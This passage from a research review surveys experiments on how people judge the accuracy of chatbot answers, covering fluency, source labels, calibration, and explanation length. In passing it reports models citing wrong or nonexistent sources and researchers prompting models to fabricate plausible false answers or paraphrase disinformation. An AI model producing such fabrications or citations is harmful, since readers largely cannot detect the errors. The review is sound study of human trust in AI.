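Knowledge may also help only when something prompts people to use it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why judging whether a statement is true on first seeing it weakens the effect, and they note that the protection seems to fade after about two days. The dispute matters less for everyday chatbot use, because people mostly ask about things they don't know and have little to recall under either model. It matters more for professionals who use a chatbot in their own field and count on noticing its mistakes.

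### Ease within a single machine answer

A user who reads an answer only once sees no repetition, so any effect of fluency must come from how the answer reads. Machine prose does seem to be easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many genres, then showed 254 Czech speakers short passages from its continuations paired with passages from the original authors' continuations. Participants found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the easier passage was human-written, and those who got no feedback identified the author correctly only 55% of the time.

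Ease varied in this experiment, but the researchers didn't measure belief, as they never asked participants whether anything in the text was true. They had also told the model that its text need not be factually correct. Most participants were young and highly educated, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Zhang and colleagues measured belief in accurate and fabricated text while keeping ease of reading constant. They gave 81 people short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China but matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the summaries had no label, the fabricated ones averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p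 = .43).

The researchers call this a "Fluency Trap", in which people judge the truth of a text by how professional it sounds. Some participants' comments fit that explanation: one said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged accuracy by the wording and flow. But all the summaries were equally fluent, so the experiment can't show that fluency convinced people. The researchers had excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the subjects, and the remaining participants may have had no way to tell whether a summary was accurate, in which case they might have done just as badly with clumsy text.

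There are other reasons for caution about the result. Each participant rated only one unlabelled summary, so the comparison is between different people. The unlabelled fabrications were about silk and matcha, while the unlabelled accurate text was about quantum computing, which may seem harder to believe whatever the wording. With so few ratings, the study also can't rule out a modest ability to spot the fabrications. People clearly have such an ability in other settings. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by more than one standard deviation (d = 1.12). But news stories, unlike the early history of silk, often cover topics readers know something about.

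Participants in Zhang's experiment did much better with evidence beside the text. When a sidebar showed how many of the claims had been verified, accurate summaries averaged 8.08 and fabrications 3.93. This is a best case, because the researchers set the sidebar's values by hand, so they were always right. A working version would have to compute them, and in a technical test the most useful input was whether the model's repeated answers agreed. The result still shows that people who couldn't judge the text would readily use a better cue.

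To isolate the effect of ease of reading, an experiment would need to present both true and false claims, each in easier and harder wording. The font experiments did something close to this for single sentences. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) comes nearer to it with machine-written text, since its readers saw different wordings of the same content, but the versions differed in much more than ease.

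Researchers wrote ten paragraphs about artificial sweeteners and weight that stated the same facts in tones ranging from very hedged ("speculative", "tentative") to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then rewrote each paragraph in a chain of 100 steps, with instructions each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the original paragraphs scored from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4.

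About 200 people then read one hedged and one assertive paragraph, in either original or rewritten form. On a seven-point scale, rewriting raised the average credibility rating of the hedged text from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of the assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the rewritten text's level of confidence more appropriate, even for the hedged paragraph, where the model had removed some of the doubts. But the rewriting did not make them more willing to use artificial sweeteners.

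Credibility rose in both cases, so greater assertiveness can't be the whole explanation. Readers may have responded to the smoother prose, the moderate tone, or the removal of the originals' odd phrasing, such as calling a dietary finding a mathematical fact, which few people would trust. Nobody asked readers how easy the texts were to read, so this experiment can't show that fluency was the cue.

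In a companion experiment, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words over 100 successive rewrites. It lost half of its hedges in the first rewrite but kept the name of the city through all 100. Readers of the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and they noticed that it told them less. Few answers go through 100 rewrites, but when an assistant summarises a page written by another model, the text has already passed through two models.

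### Repetition across answers

Chatbots can also repeat a claim, either across several answers or through text that many people generate with the same models and publish. This is closer to the laboratory experiments on illusory truth, and it doesn't require any single answer to be especially easy to read. *Slopaganda* (2025), an essay on propaganda and generative AI, argues that cheap machine text will strengthen the effect by repeatedly exposing people to the same narratives, but it offers no experiment. Hassan and Barber's curve suggests that further repetition would make the most difference for claims people have seldom met, and little difference for those they have already heard dozens of times.

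*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests part of the argument with an experiment. The researchers collected copied-and-pasted posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the Covid-19 pandemic. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 paraphrase the posts, changing the vocabulary but keeping the meaning. They showed 1,200 Americans the copied posts, the paraphrased posts or unrelated control posts.

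Compared with the control posts, the paraphrased posts made people think more others agreed with the campaign's broad story, but the copied posts did not. The paraphrases also increased belief in the specific false claim, but only for some political groups. An abstract for an earlier talk, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, identifies the group as Republicans. That abstract also presented paraphrasing as more persuasive than copying, but the published paper reports little evidence of a difference between the two on most outcomes.

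Dash and colleagues varied the form of the repetition but not how easy the posts were to read, so their results don't show that fluency was the cause. The effect on perceived agreement suggests another explanation. Ten differently worded posts look like the views of ten people who agree, and readers who don't know that one program wrote them all may reasonably count that agreement as evidence.

The posts came from social media, so applying this to chatbot answers is an inference, but the same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. Someone who asks an assistant the same question on Monday and Friday, and gets the same answer in different words, may feel that the second answer confirms the first. Sometimes it does, but a model can also repeat a mistake, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting the Ds in its own name, and each repetition makes the wrong answer more familiar.

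## What people believe about machines as sources

The same sentence can seem more or less reliable depending on who the reader thinks wrote it. People reading a chatbot's answer know that a machine wrote it, and may already have opinions about machines. Researchers study these opinions with questionnaires, and with experiments in which everyone reads the same text and only the stated author changes. Any difference in ratings must then come from what readers believe about the author.

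### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the MAIN model, in which four features of a medium (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability) act as cues that trigger mental shortcuts about credibility. Agency refers to the apparent source. A line such as "written by a computer" can trigger the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, precise and free of motives. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic*, lists the model among the theories that researchers on automated journalism use most. The heuristic can make an answer seem more likely to be right without making it sound more confident, so a reader may trust "Gate 24" more from a machine than from a person even if it sounds equally sure from both.

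Sundar and Kim (2019) tested the idea by having 160 people make airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more willing to give the machine their credit card details. Those who already believed strongly that machines are trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than other participants did, but the two groups didn't differ in what they told the human. The theory predicts this pattern because a belief about machines should matter only when the source is a machine.

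*Machine heuristic*, a 2024 paper, describes a seven-item scale for measuring the belief. The researchers wrote survey items based on their own definition and on 270 people's answers to open-ended questions about machines. Another 448 people rated the items, and exploratory factor analysis showed which ones people tended to answer alike. A third survey, with 411 people, confirmed the same grouping. The team also found six sets of words that make up people's picture of machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The surveys show that people answer the scale's items consistently, but separate experiments are needed to find out whether a high score leads anyone to believe a particular statement.

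Two experiments from 2026 used the heuristic to predict trust in AI sources. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 American adults that either an AI or a human fact-checker had flagged a piece of misinformation. Trust depended both on the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person and on the belief that it lacks human judgement. People were more likely to believe it lacks human judgement when the checker weighed evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news, although they understood the evidence-based method better.

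Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the tweet as more credible, objective and accurate, but ratings did not differ significantly overall between the human and the bot. They differed only among people who endorsed the heuristic strongly, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. A high score on the heuristic scale was therefore associated at least partly with trust in general, and the scale may measure a readiness to believe news as well as a belief about machines. The sample was also too small to detect a small effect of the author, and the effects of AI labels are small.

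### What an AI label does to identical text

In most recent experiments, an AI label makes a news story less credible, the opposite of what we would expect if readers applied the machine heuristic. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, half true and half false. Each headline had a human-written original and a ChatGPT version, and each participant saw one of the two. Half of the participants rated accuracy on a six-point scale, and the others rated how likely they were to share the headline.

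Labelling ChatGPT's headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart. Ratings fell by a similar amount for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Labelling false headlines "false" lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.58 points. Across accuracy and sharing combined, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and the "false" label by 9.33, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". Ratings of unlabelled headlines did not change when they appeared among labelled ones.

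A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested why the label lowers ratings. Some participants learned that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished the style. Others learned that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings by 0.08 points under the last definition and by 0.10 when participants got no definition. It had no significant effect under the other two definitions. People seem to rate labeled articles lower because they assume no journalist was involved.

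This explanation limits how far the headline experiments apply to chatbots. Newspaper readers expect a reporter to have checked the story and lose that assurance when they learn a machine wrote it, but chatbot users never expected a reporter. However, Li and Aral found a similar penalty for identical search results, so the distrust isn't confined to news.

### What readers say when they don't know the source

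Altay and Gilardi's control group, which saw no labels, rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its rating by 0.21 points, which almost cancels that advantage. In this experiment, the machine's style raised belief while readers' opinion of machines lowered it. A study that compared labelled AI headlines with unlabelled human ones would have found almost no difference and missed both effects.

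*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (2025) shows the effect of style on its own. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues had three older models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, rebut 1,498 false claims that professional fact-checkers had already rebutted. They then showed 99 Americans five pairs of articles each, with one human and one machine-written article on the same claim, and didn't tell them that AI was involved. The researchers picked human articles of about 350 words to match the length of the models' articles, although the professionals' articles averaged 765 words overall.

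Readers preferred the machine's article in about 62% of the 495 comparisons, whether they were asked about clarity, completeness or persuasiveness. When asked why, many described the machine-written articles as more objective, calmer and more professional, and some called the human ones "angry" or "accusatory". The readers didn't know a machine was involved, so they must have inferred objectivity, the quality at the centre of the machine heuristic, from the prose rather than from a belief about machines.

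The comments came from an open question, so they show why some readers chose as they did, but not how much more objective the average reader found the text. The study didn't check the articles' accuracy, and the researchers note that the models sometimes cited sources that were wrong or didn't exist. In an automated text analysis, the machine-written articles expressed less certainty than the human ones, but this difference didn't reliably predict which article a reader preferred. A neutral tone and tidy structure can apparently make an article convincing even when it doesn't claim certainty.

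In ordinary chatbot use, people know the answer comes from a machine and see its style at the same time. A user who calls an assistant objective may therefore be reporting a belief about computers, a reaction to the even tone, or both, and a survey of users can't separate the two.

### When people trust the machine more and when less

People's views of a machine as a source should depend on the kind of question. The National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* explains that people expect machines to be objective and predictable, but worse than people at tasks that need interpretation. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, a report on two German surveys, makes a similar point about automated news. Researchers have mostly tested weather forecasts, earthquake reports and financial results, which leave little room for interpretation.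 Even on these topics, some found that readers favoured the machine, some that they favoured the human, and others no difference. Any differences were small. Preferences also vary among readers. Altay and Gilardi cite a Dutch study in which journalists preferred articles labelled as human-written, while other readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written.

Advice on factual puzzles looks like the strongest case for the heuristic, but much of language models' advantage over human advisers there must come from what the models write. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, so hard that an earlier group had averaged 47%. Participants then discussed some of the questions by text message with an adviser. Language models persuaded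 them 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants, who wrote their own arguments, so the advice differed as well as the source. In another of the team's experiments, some participants got only a line saying which answer the "LLM Assistant" thought correct. That persuaded people much less than a conversation did, although the stated source was the same.

Labels can also make no difference to how persuasive a message is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages shifted views by almost ten percentage points on average whichever label people saw. The source may matter more for headlines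 because readers can weigh an argument on its merits but have nothing to check in a headline.

It may also matter whether the reader thinks of the system as a computer or as someone to talk to. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 American adults one of three short videos, or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as social companions. On seven-point scales, people who saw the companion video rated the models as more human-like than the other groups did (2.62 against 2.15) and credited them with more thought and emotion. But their average trust in the models' outputs was the lowest of the four groups (4.31), and people who saw the tool video had the highest (4.77).

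In a second study, 604 people answered factual questions using replies from a fictitious assistant called Theta, some of which contradicted themselves. One reply said that visitors can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to follow the contradictory replies. Knowing how a model produces text may lead readers to check the text instead of assuming that a computer must be consistent. However, the participants had little technical background, and people with more AI literacy might respond differently.

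### Expecting an AI to fail where a person would

People also make the opposite mistake and treat the system like a person. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, so we can infer a lot about what a person knows from one right answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend this reasoning to language models. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule people follow when they see one answer and form an expectation about another.

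Each survey respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs likely to prompt one, and used it to choose later questions. They collected 18,972 examples. People generalise in regular ways, since BERT predicted whether they would revise their estimate on new pairs with an AUC of .81, against .60 for a rule based only on whether the answer shown was right. They also learn more from errors. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

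When users judge what a model can do from its answers to other questions, a more capable model can be worse to use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus asks it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who sees B succeed at multivariable calculus assumes it can do the easier kinds too, asks all three in equal numbers, and gets right answers two thirds of the time.

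To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's results:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the reader's estimate after seeing one other answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Wrong answers lose points, as on some tests, so the model is worth using only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 99% when α = 99. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

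| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | .466 | .397 | .393 | .392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | .512 | .393 | .384 | .381 |
| GPT-3.5 | .528 | .397 | .386 | .382 |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .408 | .386 | .379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst at the strictest threshold, 99%. The researchers conclude that large models can induce false confidence. However, the differences at that threshold are tiny and may be partly due to chance. The score there depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so the figures imply that readers would give a wrong answer from either GPT-4 or the much weaker Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. These estimates also came from BERT's predictions of how respondents would judge the answers, not from people judging each model. Current models get most of these benchmark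 questions right, so the scores are weak evidence of how often those models would mislead anyone today.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the work, reports that participants predicted people's answers well but models' answers much worse. The result comes from a small side experiment with 585 pairs of questions in chemistry and logic. When participants became more confident that a person would be right, that person usually was, but the link was much less clear for models. Participants knew that each answer came from a human or an AI system but not which, so they applied the same reasoning to both. It worked better for people because people's knowledge fits together in familiar ways.

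A person who can define metaphor can usually recognise one, but language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that would be easy for people who understood it, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

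People may also judge an AI by how hard a task would be for a human. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) found that people treat an AI's failure on an easy task, or its success on a hard one, as strong evidence about its overall ability. In their field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust more when they looked less like the answer a person would expect, even though they were no less informative.

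In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors increased. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about one cent more than errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference, but they lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more.

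The researchers suggest that people will accept a tool that fails in ways a person wouldn't if they can tell where it fails, as they accept a calculator that can't hold a conversation. Their experiment made the pattern of errors easy to learn because participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the errors. Chatbot users get neither, and they may not know an answer was wrong if nobody corrects it.

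## How accurately readers judge default answers

People's beliefs about machines would matter less if people could tell whether an answer was right by reading it. Steyvers and colleagues have tested this most fully, in a paper later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### The Irvine experiment

For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 122 native English speakers in the United States through the study-recruitment website Prolific. Forty-one judged GPT-3.5's answers and 39 judged PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects from high-school to professional level. The other 42 judged GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions.

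Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of an answer it had already chosen. One question asks what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's explanation opens with the answer, velocity, discusses the conservation of momentum, and ends with "Therefore, the correct answer is [A] Velocity." This answer is right, but the same prompt also produced the explanations for wrong answers.

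Participants with multiple-choice questions estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right, then chose an answer themselves, using the model's reply and their own knowledge. The trivia group gave only the estimate, because the researchers thought that asking for an answer would tempt people to look it up.

| Model and questions | Answers right | Model's ECE | Readers' ECE | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
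|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | .104 | .264 | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | .154 | .291 | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | .141 | .165 | .781 | .592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was .16 for GPT-3.5, .14 for PaLM 2 and .19 for GPT-4o mini. In a later experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

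The calibration gap was .16 for GPT-3.5 and .14 for PaLM 2, but only .02 for the trivia model. On multiple-choice questions, the models were also overconfident, but less so than their readers. A separate measure, overconfidence error, counts only the bins where the average estimate exceeds accuracy and weights each by the size of that estimate. For multiple-choice readers it was .220 and .229, not far below their full calibration error. For trivia readers it was .084, about half their full calibration error, which suggests that they also rated some answers too low.

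The data on people's choices combine these multiple-choice groups with 120 other participants, who read explanations reworded to sound more or less sure. Participants didn't pick the model's answer in 18% of responses. In those cases they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Overruling the model therefore lowered their overall accuracy by about one percentage point (.18 × 6). This is consistent with the accuracy they reached, which was 51% with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model alone, and 45% with PaLM 2, compared with 47% for the model alone.

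People were more likely to overrule a model when it was wrong. The two models together were right about half the time, so they must have been right on about 52% of the questions where people accepted their answer, compared with 39% where people rejected it. Someone who rejected the answer and guessed among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time. Participants thus had some sense of which answers were weak and some knowledge of better ones, but too little of either to do better than the models.

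### How much depends on the questions

According to UC Irvine's announcement (2025), the study found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' output. Whether they do depends on how often the model is right. The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which meant including many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 was right 63% of the time on the full question sets and 55% on the selected questions, compared with 51% and 50% for PaLM 2 and 85% and 63% for GPT-4o mini.

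The published figures imply that readers' average estimate for GPT-3.5 was at most about 81% (.55 + .264), because ECE can't be smaller than the distance between the average estimate and overall accuracy. The same calculation gives limits of 79% for PaLM 2 and 80% for the trivia model. If readers had also given an average of 80% on the full sets, their estimates would have been 17 points too high for GPT-3.5, 29 points too high for PaLM 2 and 5 points too low for GPT-4o mini. Readers might have raised their estimates for the easier questions, but probably not by much, since they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

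So the selection of questions doesn't seem to explain the overestimation on multiple-choice questions, but it may explain it on trivia. The selection affects the discrimination gap less, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. An even spread of confidence could still have raised the models' AUC, since scores that vary widely have more room to separate answers, but this doesn't seem to have happened, because their AUC was about as high or higher on the full sets (.78 for GPT-3.5, .73 for PaLM 2 and .85 for GPT-4o mini). Nobody tested readers on the full sets, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

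The explanations were also somewhat artificial. A chatbot usually writes its answer and its reasons in one reply, whereas these models had to justify an answer they couldn't change. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that makes the answer look likely, much as people come to think better of an option after choosing it. A system that works through a problem before answering might reveal more doubt. However, the models that Sadi and colleagues tested didn't have to justify a fixed answer, and their hedging still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

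### How much depends on the readers

Few participants knew much about the subjects. In earlier research, online workers without specialised knowledge scored 35% on similar multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Such readers are useful for studying what an explanation conveys, because they have little else to go on. But the model's confidence reflects what it learned in training, while a layperson's estimate rests mostly on a paragraph of text. Better wording might close part of the discrimination gap, but the rest may come from readers' lack of knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the two.

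There is little evidence that experts judge answers more accurately, though one would expect them to. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% had an AUC of .600 on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with .579 for the others, and the difference was not reliable. These participants were laypeople rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about real specialists. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with only 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex clinical cases.

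Outside the laboratory, people can look things up. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other online sources. The Irvine figures describe judgement from reading alone, so people who check answers may end up with fewer wrong beliefs than the figures suggest. But nobody checks everything, and choosing which answers to check requires the ability to spot doubtful ones, which readers in the experiment lacked.

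In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate answers when it was wrong. Participants who said they were familiar with a topic also did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

People don't always think more highly of the AI's answers than of their own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that participants who made decisions with a language model's help rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the model's at 3.41. This doesn't contradict the Irvine result, because someone can rate the AI lower than themselves and still rate it too highly. But it suggests that people agreed with the AI on 82% of multiple-choice questions partly because those questions were hard for laypeople, and partly because they trust machines in general.

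### Whether the result holds for newer models

All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of readers' estimates with model confidence for the same answers on a model from 2025 or 2026. Research on newer models covers only one of the two.

Model accuracy has risen, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of .086. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 77% of the time (ECE .067), and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time (ECE .344). The questions differ from those in the Irvine study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be about correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 points too high for Flash-Lite. Whether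 people overestimate an AI's accuracy therefore depends on which AI they are using, and the wording of its answers may do little to help them judge.

The comparison also assumes that model confidence is a good standard. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites research in which semantic entropy, a method that compares a model's repeated answers by meaning, had an average AUC of .79 over 30 combinations of model and task. That score is close to the Irvine models' and still leaves many errors undetected. In one of the paper's examples, a model that uses its confidence to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must withhold more than half of its right answers. Readers whose confidence matched the model's would still be misled fairly often.

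Some measures of model confidence also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own and answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user appeared to have given them and as high as 60% when the model did. The paper found no clear difference overall between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. A measure like that would make the discrimination gap much smaller, but only by making the model worse, without any improvement in readers. The overconfidence also affects pTrue, the method the Irvine team used for trivia, but their trivia model was somewhat underconfident, so the bias probably didn't inflate its scores much.

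People still don't reliably spot a model's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people working with a language model were more accurate than the model alone, as in the Irvine study. But participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, sometimes after questioning it until it contradicted itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found only one that led users both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than when they saw only the solution.

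In experiments with reasoning puzzles, Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to recognise an unreliable assistant. Participants discussed five questions, one after another, with an assistant that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in this condition.

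Arguing for the truth helped the assistants only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. This implies that people could use what they knew but couldn't tell from the arguments which side was right. These were not default answers, because the researchers had told each assistant which side to argue. A model that is simply mistaken may argue less skilfully.

### How sure the AI seems

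Nahar and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 100 how sure the AI seemed. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies to 36 general questions, many about popular beliefs such as what happens if you swallow gum. For each question they prepared a true answer, a false one and a refusal. To get the false answer, they told the model to change something important in the true one, keep the answer believable and add no warnings. The true and false answers were each two short sentences long.

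One group of participants saw nine true answers and nine fabricated ones. The others saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason, and equal numbers of true and fabricated answers. Participants rated the AI as 9.5 points more confident in true answers than in fabricated ones (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 12.2), and 45.6 points more confident in answers of either kind than in refusals. The published averages imply ratings of roughly 80% for true answers, 71% for fabrications and 30% for refusals.

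The AI therefore seemed almost as confident in its fabricated answers as in its true ones. It isn't obvious why there was any difference, since both kinds were equally short and the prompt for fabrications ruled out warnings. Participants may have noticed that a claim was doubtful and assumed that the AI had doubts too, as they might with a person. If so, their ratings of its confidence reflect their own opinion of the answer as well as its style.

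Participants had some ability to spot fabrications, rating the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and fabricated ones at about 3.1. The gap was smaller among people who strongly dislike uncertainty (0.72 points) than among those who mind it less (0.93). The published averages aren't enough to calculate an AUC, so it is unclear whether these participants did better than those at Irvine. These participants probably had an easier task, because many had heard of the misconceptions before.

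Nahar and colleagues found no reliable sign that occasional refusals make people more likely to believe an AI's other answers. Refusals could have this effect because a person who sometimes says "I don't know" seems to choose their statements carefully. Participants rated the AIs that sometimes refused as 0.6 points more confident in their true answers and 3.6 points more confident in their fabrications than the AI that always answered. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out increases of more than about 4 points for true answers or 7 for fabrications. Participants didn't rate the refusing AIs' answers as more accurate either.

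But participants had no good reason to trust these AIs more or to take their refusals as a sign of care. The researchers assigned refusals to questions by rotation, so an AI was no more likely to refuse a question it would have answered wrongly, and half of the answers it did give were false. The study doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that refused mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and people might need feedback on its answers to notice the pattern.

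## Answer length and explanation detail

Readers who can't judge an answer's content can still see its length, and chatbots usually write long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tests models on requests that need only a short reply, and many models added context, qualifiers or restatements. Among 57 models, newer ones were slightly wordier (r = .21), though models of the same age differed widely. To test how the extra text affects readers, experimenters keep the answer the same and vary the amount of explanation.

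### Longer explanations of the same answer

In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine explanations for each answer, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The prompt for the long version didn't mention length, so the models wrote as much as they normally would. The median was 115 words for GPT-3.5, 95 for GPT-4o mini and 64 for PaLM 2. The prompt for the short version asked for as few words as possible, and the medians fell to 34, 24 and 24 words, respectively. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

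Readers gave higher estimates to long explanations than to short ones, and higher estimates to short ones than to statements without reasons. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short explanations versus none.

The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with bare statements of certainty. The Bayes factor for that comparison was .23, so the data fit "no difference" about four times better than they fit a difference. Length therefore raised readers' estimates by roughly the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong, which makes calibration worse for readers who already overestimate the model. Both AUCs were a little lower than the .59 to .60 that readers achieved with default explanations,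 probably because the experimenters varied the certainty phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, and readers took those phrases seriously.

All nine versions, even the shortest, stated a level of certainty, so none was a bare answer. The instruction to sound unsure also changed the reasoning. For the question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long unsure explanation suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible. Readers of that version saw a bad argument as well as a hedge, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length.

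### Answers with and without reasons

An earlier experiment showed how closely people follow an explanation, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 online workers into five groups that differed in the help they received, and had each worker judge 20 claims that people had written to be hard to check. Workers without help judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages per claim got 73% right and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who read a ChatGPT explanation got 74% right and took 1.0 minutes.

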